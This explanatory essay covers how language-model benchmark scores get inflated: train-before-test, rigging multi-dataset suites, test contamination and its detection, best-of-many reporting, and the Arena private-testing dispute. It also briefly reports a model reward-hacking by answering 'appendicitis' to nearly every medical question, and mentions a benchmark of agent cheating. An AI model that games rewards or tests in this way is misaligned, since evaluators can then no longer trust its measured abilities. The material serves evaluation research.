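The broadest test so far is by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after fine-tuning every model on that benchmark's training data. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the rankings agreed. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks typically agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs of models before fine-tuning and about 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

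The benchmarks could agree on the new order and still be wrong, because they might all now be measuring how well a model takes to fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can blur this with underlying ability. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this concern. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, how well a model predicted ordinary text before the fine-tuning was a good guide to its benchmark rank afterward, with a tau of 0.78. Tau was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use.

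In the same study, one factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after the models received the same training, up from 70% without it. Treating ability as a single scale is therefore a good approximation, at least for these models and tests. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple choice. The researchers left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance because more than a fifth of the models did not improve. A single scale may fit less well for large models doing long programming tasks.

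The most serious practical obstacle is that an evaluator can fine-tune a model freely only if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. For a closed model, the evaluator depends on whatever fine-tuning service the company offers, and some companies make this difficult. Zhang and colleagues reply that the problem lies with the company, and that wider use of their method would give companies a reason to make access easier. That seems optimistic, because a company at the top of an ordinary leaderboard has little to gain from a procedure that could show its lead came partly from practice.

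Many newer benchmarks also come without training data, so the evaluator has to find some, and the choice affects the score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets meant to teach reasoning. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. A benchmark designer would have to pick one dataset, and developers would have reason to lobby for whichever suited their models, or to quietly train towards it.

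Fine-tuning also makes evaluation much slower. Wang and Heckel timed it for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An ordinary evaluation took 19 minutes, and fine-tuning added about ten hours, so the whole procedure took about 32 times as long. Zhang and colleagues argue that a designer could save some of that time by running fewer benchmarks, since the rankings agree so much better after fine-tuning.

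Wang and Heckel's own version needs almost no training data. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer. It then answers the test questions many times, and the training rewards its most frequent answer to each one, without using the answer key. This takes 6.6 times the resources of an ordinary evaluation, and it raised the correlation between model rankings on two maths benchmarks from 0.58 to 0.91. The method is a poor fit for programming, where the most common answer is not reliably the right one. It can also fail badly, because a model can earn the reward by giving the same answer to every question. When the researchers skipped the practice question on a test of medical diagnosis, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases.

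Another gap in the theory is that it treats all test-specific effort as interchangeable, so that shared training can stand in for whatever a developer has done privately. This is plausible for practice with a question format, but much less so for a model that has memorised the answers to the test items, since no reasonable amount of shared practice would give its rivals the same advantage. Tune-before-test remedies unequal practice, but a designer would still need another defence against leaks.

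### Rigging a suite of tests

Many leaderboards combine dozens of datasets into one ranking, and the method of combining them also affects how hard it is to reach first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats such a suite as an election in which the datasets are the voters and the models are the candidates. Training a model on one dataset's items is then like bribing one voter to move a favoured candidate up the ballot. Political scientists and computer scientists had already studied this problem as "shift bribery".

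When a ranking uses average scores, it is easy to work out the smallest number of datasets that a developer must train on to put its model first. Suppose a model averages 60% over 24 tasks and the leader averages 70%, so the model is 240 points behind in total. If it scores 40% on each of its four weakest tasks, perfect scores on those four would add 4 × 60 = 240 points. The developer could therefore tie with the leader by cheating on a sixth of the suite.

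Other rules make this harder. Under the mean win rate, a model's result on each task is the share of models that it matches or beats, and the leaderboard averages those shares. A perfect score on a task therefore gives the model only first place on that task, however much its score has risen. Under pairwise majority, the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. Gordienko and colleagues calculated the minimum for every model on two real leaderboards, and the table gives the figure for the median model.

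| Scoring rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A developer in second or third place is more likely to cheat than one with a median model, because it has more to gain and less far to climb. On MMLU, if the leaderboard used average scores, three of the 22 models (14%) could be first after training on at most five subjects, and one of those three is the existing leader. Under the mean win rate or pairwise majority, only the leader could (5%). On BIG-Bench Hard, the number of such models falls from about 44 under average scores to about 22 under the mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. The choice of rule helps against serious contenders too, though on BIG-Bench Hard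 it still leaves quite a few within reach of first place.

All these numbers overstate the developer's gain. They are based on the assumption that training on a dataset brings a perfect score on it and does no harm elsewhere, but real leaks often help only partly and can make a model worse at other things. They also leave out any response from rivals, though the game above suggests that rivals would respond.

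Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This offers little protection because real suites are small enough for ordinary software to find the exact answer, as the researchers did to fill in their own table.

The mean win rate has a serious drawback, because a model's result depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, originally ranked models by mean win rate but used average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly for that reason. Returning to the mean win rate makes a ranking harder to game but easier to change by adding or removing other models.

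### Does a shared leaderboard make models alike?

If every developer trains towards the same leaderboard, their models might end up with the same strengths and weaknesses. Raman and colleagues studied this with a different game, in which developers invest in real capabilities, such as coding, maths and writing. Each developer tries to maximise its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, minus the cost of its investment.

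This game can have a pure equilibrium even when models are very close, because a small improvement raises the win rate only slightly, so the reward never jumps. Returns on investment must also diminish fast enough. For example, with a standard formula for the chance of winning, it is enough for capability to grow as *a*·log(1 + investment) with *a* no greater than 1.

Whether the models become alike depends mostly on what each developer is good at. If all developers turn investment into capability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they all build models with the same profile. If each has its own strength, they may specialise. In one of the paper's examples, each of two developers is four times as productive as the other in one of two skills, and each invests only in its own. But developers with different strengths can still build similar models. In another example, two developers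 with very different methods end up with almost identical profiles, because the leaderboard gives nearly two-thirds of the weight to one skill and both find it worth investing in.

Raman and colleagues then examined LM Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. They found little sign of a single profile shared by all developers. Developers fell into clusters, with Google's and Meta's models relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and maths. Some differences lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was above or below expectation in every quarter. The differences shrank later in the period. As they acknowledge, these results do not establish what the leaderboard itself caused, because models and competition changed together.

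Overall performance converged much more clearly. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 rating points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

If the same thing is happening on other leaderboards, overtaking now takes less effort, and Chen and colleagues' condition for an unstable contest is easier to meet. But the rewards may be changing too. Usage on OpenRouter spread out over the same period, and by one measure of concentration, the effective number of developers sharing it rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. If customers now divide their business among several good models, the extra reward for placing first rather than second may be smaller, which would make the contest more stable. Nobody has yet measured that extra reward well enough to say which effect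 is larger.

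## Training on the test and on its kind of question

Developers can prepare a model for a test deliberately or by accident. The preparation ranges from training it on the answers, which nearly everyone calls cheating, to giving it ordinary exercises of a similar kind, which looks more like teaching.

### How test material reaches a model

Test material can enter a language model's training at either of its two broad stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then uses worked examples and graded attempts to make the model good at answering questions and carrying out tasks.

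The simplest way for test items to get into training data is through a web crawl, which picks up published items and copies quoted in papers, tutorials and forum posts.

Test items can also enter training data in reworded form, as when someone translates a question, changes the names in it or builds a new dataset out of an old benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, lists this among the known routes. Developers create more such copies when they use a model to rephrase web pages for extra training text. Nemotron-CC, a collection of pretraining data, contains 6.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 1.9 trillion are rephrased text, and it includes five different rewordings of its best pages. A benchmark item on one of those pages could turn into five more that no longer match the original.

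Developers sometimes create synthetic data by showing a strong model a few benchmark questions and asking for thousands more like them. Some of the results may be near-copies, while others share only the type of problem.

A developer can also choose documents that resemble the test without changing their text. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple ranked web documents by their similarity to practice examples from ten well-known benchmarks and trained models on the top tenth. These models matched the scores of strong existing methods with 35% to 55% of the computing power. Using the real test items to rank documents raised the average score only from 62.3% to 62.4%, so a developer using this method has little reason to use the test items.

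Post-training can also target a benchmark's format. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, developers' technical reports began to describe similar practices in pretraining from late 2023. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added instructions and answers to their pretraining data, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of theirs to look more like question answering.

Contamination is deliberate when a developer knows that training data overlaps with a test and keeps it, or chooses data because it resembles the test. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened, because the same file of maths problems could have come from a web crawl, a supplier or a request for problems like those in the test.

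Even with full access to the training data, it can be hard to judge whether a developer trained on a test deliberately. Olmo 3's developers publish all of its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team had filtered its data for test items and fixed the error once it knew. The contamination was very probably accidental, since few developers who cheated would publish the evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against concluding that Olmo is worse than models whose data nobody can inspect.

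Developers also raise benchmark scores in ways that are deliberate but not dishonest. The makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining data partly by testing small changes on benchmarks. They may have wanted a better model and had no other way to measure improvement.

### Searching the training data

Researchers usually look for contamination by comparing a benchmark's text with the training data. OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark, and GPT-4's for matching runs of 50 characters. This requires access to the training data, so outsiders can do it only for the few models with open data.

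Rewording defeats these checks. Suppose a test contains this item:

*A baker sells 12 loaves before noon and twice as many after noon. Each loaf costs $3. How much money does she take in?*

And suppose the training data contains this one:

*A garage washes 12 cars in the morning and double that number in the afternoon, charging $3 for each. What are its earnings for the day?*

Both items take the same three steps to reach the same answer, $108. A model that has learned the second item has effectively seen the first, yet the two have no two consecutive words in common. A filter loose enough to catch this pair would also remove an enormous amount of text unrelated to the test.

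Spiesberger and colleagues call such pairs semantic duplicates, meaning that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They used software to find texts with similar meanings, then had an AI model judge the closest matches. Every item in the test set of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate in the Olmo 3 data. So did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. The researchers then ran published filters, including those for GPT-4, Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the pairs. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the filters removed about 11% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

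Developers can also compare the meaning of training and test items, at least for small datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items, which combined exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a judgement of meaning. That check involved about five million possible pairs, but pretraining data can run to billions of documents. Spiesberger and colleagues could search only 1% of Olmo's.

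A test designer can help developers keep a benchmark out of their training data by placing a canary string, a line of random characters, in every file. Developers can then drop any document that contains the string. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on text that included it. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, helped to popularise the idea.

Canary strings depend on developers' cooperation, and they protect only the marked copy. Anyone who pastes a question into a forum leaves the string behind. The string is also an unreliable way to detect whether a model trained on the test. A model that reproduces it may have learned it from a page about canary strings, and a model that doesn't may still have seen the questions.

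### What look-alikes do to a score

Training on leaked test items can also raise a model's score on items that did not leak, so the worked example in the first section, which assumed otherwise, may understate the effect of a leak. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by as much on the half it had never seen. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates changed almost nothing. Accuracy on TrueDetective, another mystery-solving test, stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalisation. TrueDetective is a weak check, though, because guessing scores about 24% and the model may have been too poor at the test to show improvement.

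They also tried a rate meant to be realistic, with four look-alikes of each item in every 10,000 training examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen items than copies trained on clean data. But this rate is probably too high for some benchmarks. It was based on MBPP, whose simple exercises are common in writing about programming, while the researchers found no natural look-alikes of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. Look-alikes of ZebraLogic barely helped, and one version lowered the score by more than 8 points. Look-alikes can therefore inflate a score considerably, but the effect depends on the benchmark.

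### Looking for traces in the model

When the training data is secret, outsiders have to examine the model. One approach tests for memorised wording. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, and it usually finds text it has trained on less surprising. For an item with *c* characters, the evaluator computes

(1/*c*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens).

A result closer to zero means the item was more predictable to the model. The evaluator can compare results between models, or between an item and a reworded version. This method requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. In a cruder version, the evaluator gives a model the start of an item and asks it to continue. OpenAI also looked for memorised material in models' answers when it probed SWE-bench Verified for contamination.

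Models also assign high probability to clichés and famous passages, so a high probability doesn't prove that a test item leaked. Post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can conceal contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found this by exposing models to a random half of each benchmark's questions and trying ten detection methods on the two halves.

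Another approach is to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ended. If it does much better on the earlier problems, it may have memorised them. This needs only dated problems and a reliable cut-off date. But later problems may be harder, new problems often recycle old ones, and post-training can continue after the announced cut-off.

A model with live web search may also find the answers during the test. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* cites a study in which some models' scores fell by 15% when researchers blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosted some of the test items. Evaluators can still compare scores by date with search switched off, but the result is then less informative about models that people use with search.

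### GSM1k, a twin test

The clearest way to find out whether a model has memorised a test is to write a new test of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which most developers reported scores at the time. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the new test, GSM1k.

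Writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without using a language model. They produced 2,108 problems. A second group solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and 1,419 passed this check. A further audit and a final selection to match the size of the answers in GSM8K reduced the set to 1,205.

A twin test's usefulness depends on how well it matches the original, so the researchers checked the match in several ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

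Some models still did worse on the new test, by as much as 8 percentage points. For a model near 70%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 3.6 points between its scores on two tests of this size, so small gaps in single models mean little. Nearly all of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, which is more convincing evidence. Even so, the models had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

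Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop on the new problems. This could be because those companies had filtered their data more carefully, or because strong models can solve new problems even after seeing the old ones. The researchers leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Leaks also add less to a strong model's score, so a twin test is a weak check for contamination in models that already score near the top on the original.

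The researchers also compared each model's drop with how well it predicted the wording of GSM8K. The rank correlation was 0.36, which is consistent with some memorisation but leaves much unexplained. The Llemma models predicted the text well and had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data, yet their scores barely dropped. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with synthetic feedback on its reasoning steps, had one of the largest drops but predicted the wording relatively poorly. Its training may have conveyed the correct reasoning steps without the questions themselves.

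Later research has exposed a gap in the twin-test method. Practice on similar questions raised scores on unseen items from the MuSR benchmark, so it would probably raise scores on a faithful twin as well. A drop on a twin test is good evidence of gaming, but a model that shows no drop may still have had heavy practice on that type of problem.

New problems have also shown that contamination can mislead researchers about training methods. Several studies had reported that reinforcement learning improved maths scores even when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that this happened mostly with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on well-known tests, and seldom with Meta's Llama models. It concludes that Qwen2.5's training data probably contained items from those tests. To avoid contamination, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems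 of any length. These are certain to be new, but they cover a much narrower range than problems written by people.

### How much of newer models' lead was practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked in 2024 how far practice on a type of question, without any leaked items, could explain why newer models did better. To measure the lead of models from after November 2023, they fitted this formula to the scores of their 56 models, none of which had yet gone through post-training:

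accuracy = *r* + α·max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *d*·*N*,

where *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *c* is the point at which models start to beat guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *d* is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It was more than 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, the researchers trained every model on the same data for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly, including some that had scored no better than guessing, while the newer ones gained little. Afterwards *d* was small and no longer statistically significant on either test.

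Leaked test questions could not easily explain the pattern. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in the usual format. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU, and giving all the models the same practice removed that lead. The researchers also created a lead artificially by giving practice to some older models, which then outperformed other older models by slightly more than the newer models had.

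They estimated that giving all the models the same practice cut the apparent progress since November 2023 to about a sixth, with progress measured as the best accuracy for a given amount of computing power. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. Newer models could still be better, because the comparison held computing power constant while developers were using more of it. Developers were also training small models on more data. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 roughly matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with similar training compute, and the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

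Shared practice removed the artificial lead, which came from practice, but this did not show that a genuine advantage would survive. Wang and Heckel provide some evidence that one can. They compared Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. At the 7-billion-parameter size, those versions led by an average of 27 points in published results. The lead almost vanished after Wang and Heckel's form of shared practice, but a version trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model stayed ahead.

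Qwen2.5-Math belongs to the model family that *Reasoning or Memorization?* describes as possibly contaminated, and the tests overlapped, so practice may partly have drawn out memorized answers. But the gains also shrank for Llama models, so memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Together with the 61-model study in the previous section, these results support the main finding of 2024 for small and medium-sized open-weight models. They are much weaker evidence about today's largest models.

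### When practice is real learning

Practice can teach a model skills people want, just as writing a hundred short functions makes a programmer better at writing them, which isn't considered gaming. MBPP may have many look-alikes because it tests common tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a broader version of this argument, in which developers add every common task to the training data so that models rarely get unfamiliar ones. They accept that this could make models useful even if their learning were mostly shallow, though it would change what a benchmark score means.

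How a buyer will use the model also matters. A fine-tuned model that leads the base model by 27 points gives better answers when a customer first gets it, even if the base model could catch up with practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept that ordinary scores remain useful for judging models as supplied, and recommend giving models the same practice mainly for buyers who plan to train a model further.

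The Apple experiment gives the best measurements of where practice helps and where it costs something. The researchers trained similar models on documents chosen in three ways and tested them on ten common benchmarks and 39 others:

| How the researchers chose the training documents | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| An established quality filter | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| Similarity to the ten common benchmarks | 66.5% | 44.2% |
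| Similarity to the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0% | 46.4% |

Targeting the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1. In the multitask model, this is the case where work on the test reduces ability elsewhere. Targeting 39 varied benchmarks didn't cause such a loss, and the model remained competitive on ten untargeted tests. In smaller runs, targeting up to five benchmarks brought no consistent gain on other tests, but adding more than five did. Broad practice therefore seems more likely than narrow practice to produce general ability.

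An evaluator has to look for gains beyond the test to separate learning from gaming. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If practice raises both scores, the model has probably learned something. An evaluator can also change the format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, or design the benchmark to control how much the practice tasks differ from the test tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests how well AI agents learn from experience in business tasks, spreads its rules over five practice tasks and recombines them in five new ones. If the practice tasks demonstrated the whole procedure, a gain might only mean that the agent had reused a template. If they were unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement would not show that the agent couldn't learn.

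There is no agreed standard for how different a test must be from the training questions before a higher score counts as learning. Training on questions that resemble those in MBPP raised Olmo 3's accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. This looks like real learning, but both benchmarks ask for short Python functions. A company that wants help with a million lines of old code would need evidence from work much more like its own.

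## Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also raise its published score without extra training by publishing only the best of several results. How much this inflates the score depends on the number of results and how noisy they are.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a developer tests *N* versions of a model that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and σ is the standard error. The errors average zero, but the developer publishes the score with the luckiest one. On average, that score is too high by

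*m*(*N*) × σ,

where *m*(*N*) is the average highest value in *N* draws from a standard bell curve.

| Versions tested | Average excess, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The first few extra versions produce most of the gain from luck. Going from one version to ten adds 15 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds only about 2.

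In practice, versions differ in ability, so part of the gain is usually real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the best measured score will exceed the average by *m*(*N*) × √(τ² + σ²), and a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. With 27 versions, and τ and σ both at 10 points, the best score is about 28 points above average, and about 14 of those points are due to luck.

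### How Arena ranks models

Much of the argument about this practice concerns LM Arena, which launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena calls each contest a battle.

A simple count of wins would penalise models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players in sports and games. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, it assumes that A wins with probability

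1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

Software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. It can compare two models that never faced each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of battles, and one with a 10-point lead only 51.4%.

Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating after *n* votes is roughly 347/√*n*, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Errors this large affect the ranking because the models' ratings are so close. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues noted in March 2026 that the top model was beating the twentieth only 58% of the time. That implies a lead of about 56 points, or an average of 3 points per place.

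### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this and other practices favoured a few large companies. They combined records of about 2 million battles with data on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and the study began after one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. Arena also has a financial interest, since it now earns income from developers it ranks.

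Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, shortly before the company released Llama 4. Google had 10, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that work with images. Arena answered the study point by point but did not challenge these counts.

Arena disputed how much a developer could gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points from testing only 10. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives a similar gain for that case, about 14 points.

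The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Arena simulated identical models, so its 11 points are pure luck. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that their answer depended entirely on how large they assumed those differences to be. To gain 50 points by picking the best of 20 variants, a developer would need variants whose measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. Sampling error after 3,000 votes is only about 6 points, so nearly all of the gain would reflect a real preference for the chosen variant among Arena's visitors. Arena considers helping developers find that variant part of a benchmark's job, but a rival that entered only one model would still be at a disadvantage.

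Arena is right that luck alone adds far less than 50 or 100 points when each variant has thousands of votes. But scores near the top were so close in March 2026 that a difference of 11 points equaled almost four places.

Arena also said that the bias "quickly goes to zero" as new votes arrive, but the speed depends on whether the old votes stay in the calculation. If 3,000 of them do, an 11-point bias falls to 6.6 after 2,000 new votes and to 1 after 30,000. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias at once. The bias is largest at launch, when a high score probably matters most.

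Singh and colleagues also tried the practice on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the error bars overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so visitors probably preferred one version to the other.

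#### Who gets the data

A developer that tests on Arena also receives visitors' prompts, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that 20.4% of the data had gone to OpenAI, 19.2% to Google, 29.7% to 83 open-weight models combined, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models combined. Arena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models was far too low and put their share at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open, since the study's two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's total.

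Arena showed some models more often than others. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a startup, was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. That motive is reasonable, but the practice also gives the leading developers more data.

To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy got the same amount of training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples taken from Arena. An OpenAI model then compared each copy's answers to ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores on MMLU were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain did not carry over to general knowledge questions.

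Arena pointed out that ArenaHard, unlike Arena, uses fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But by Goodhart's law, that correlation may weaken once a developer trains for the test. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, at least when an AI judges the answers, but it does not measure how many rating points a developer would gain on Arena.

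There is some reason to expect a gain there too, because 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month.

#### Was the policy secret?

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of having an "unstated policy" that let selected companies test many model variants. Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena could handle. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

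Both sides are partly right. The rules for testing unreleased models were public, but they apparently did not spell out that developers may test several variants, since Arena promised in the same reply that a future version would "explicitly state" this. Large companies clearly used private testing more than others did, but the published evidence does not show whether Arena turned anyone away or whether smaller developers didn't know they could ask.

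Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking because visitors' prompts change. The share written in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a rating based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others.

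### What Arena changed

On 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) published a revised policy that allowed developers to test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, the released model's score would be provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard.

By April 2026 the rule covered any model that a developer had tested anonymously before release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). But the policy no longer specified how many votes a model needed, only that its score would be preliminary until there were "enough".

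Arena did not adopt the study's two most important recommendations on private testing, which were to publish every submitted variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to a few variants, such as three at a time. A developer can still test many variants, see the results privately and release the best one. The label warns readers about the resulting bias, but developers still have a reason to test this way.

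### Near-identical entries

Even if private testing were banned, developers could still benefit from luck by openly entering several nearly identical models. Hays and colleagues proved that this can help even when visitors vote exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Each copy gives the developer another chance at a high score. Adding a copy also changes the competition for every other model, but that effect becomes small as votes accumulate. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially with only one or a few added copies.

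Their proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all receive the lowest score among them.

Suppose Cohere had ranked one copy of Aya-Vision-8B, A, above the other, B. If A scored 1,069 and B scored 1,052, the votes would match Cohere's ranking and both scores would stand. If the scores were reversed, the votes would contradict the ranking and both copies would receive 1,052. In either case, Cohere's best score would be the one A earned, so submitting B would not improve its chance of a high score.

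The method limits what a developer can gain by entering copies, but may not eliminate it. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per pair of models, so halving it takes four times as many votes. In simulations, the method also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers ranked their own models incorrectly. But it assumes that every entry is public, so a developer could get around it by testing 27 variants privately and withdrawing 26.

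People can also manipulate the rankings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studied dishonest voting, prompts chosen to suit one model, and extra entries chosen to help it. Using about 100,000 real votes on 55 Arena models, it estimated that each method could lift a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and that combining methods could lift it by up to 45. These are upper limits from a fairly small dataset, and in some simulations the manipulator added votes equal to a tenth of the total. The live leaderboard had over 3 million votes by May 2025, and Arena screens for bots and limits how often people can vote. But the weakness comes from the Bradley–Terry model, so any leaderboard that uses it and accepts votes, prompts or models from the public needs similar defences.

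### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model scored 1,417 points on Arena, enough for second place. The version that people could download was a different model. Meta had disclosed the difference, but in a phrase that most readers would have overlooked.

Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

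Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The experimental model was one of 27 variants and may have benefited from luck, but the published battles suggest that its style mattered too. Arena's style control, which adjusts ratings for features such as length and formatting, lowered the experimental model only from second to fifth. Either the adjustment didn't account for much of what visitors liked, or the two versions differed in more than style.

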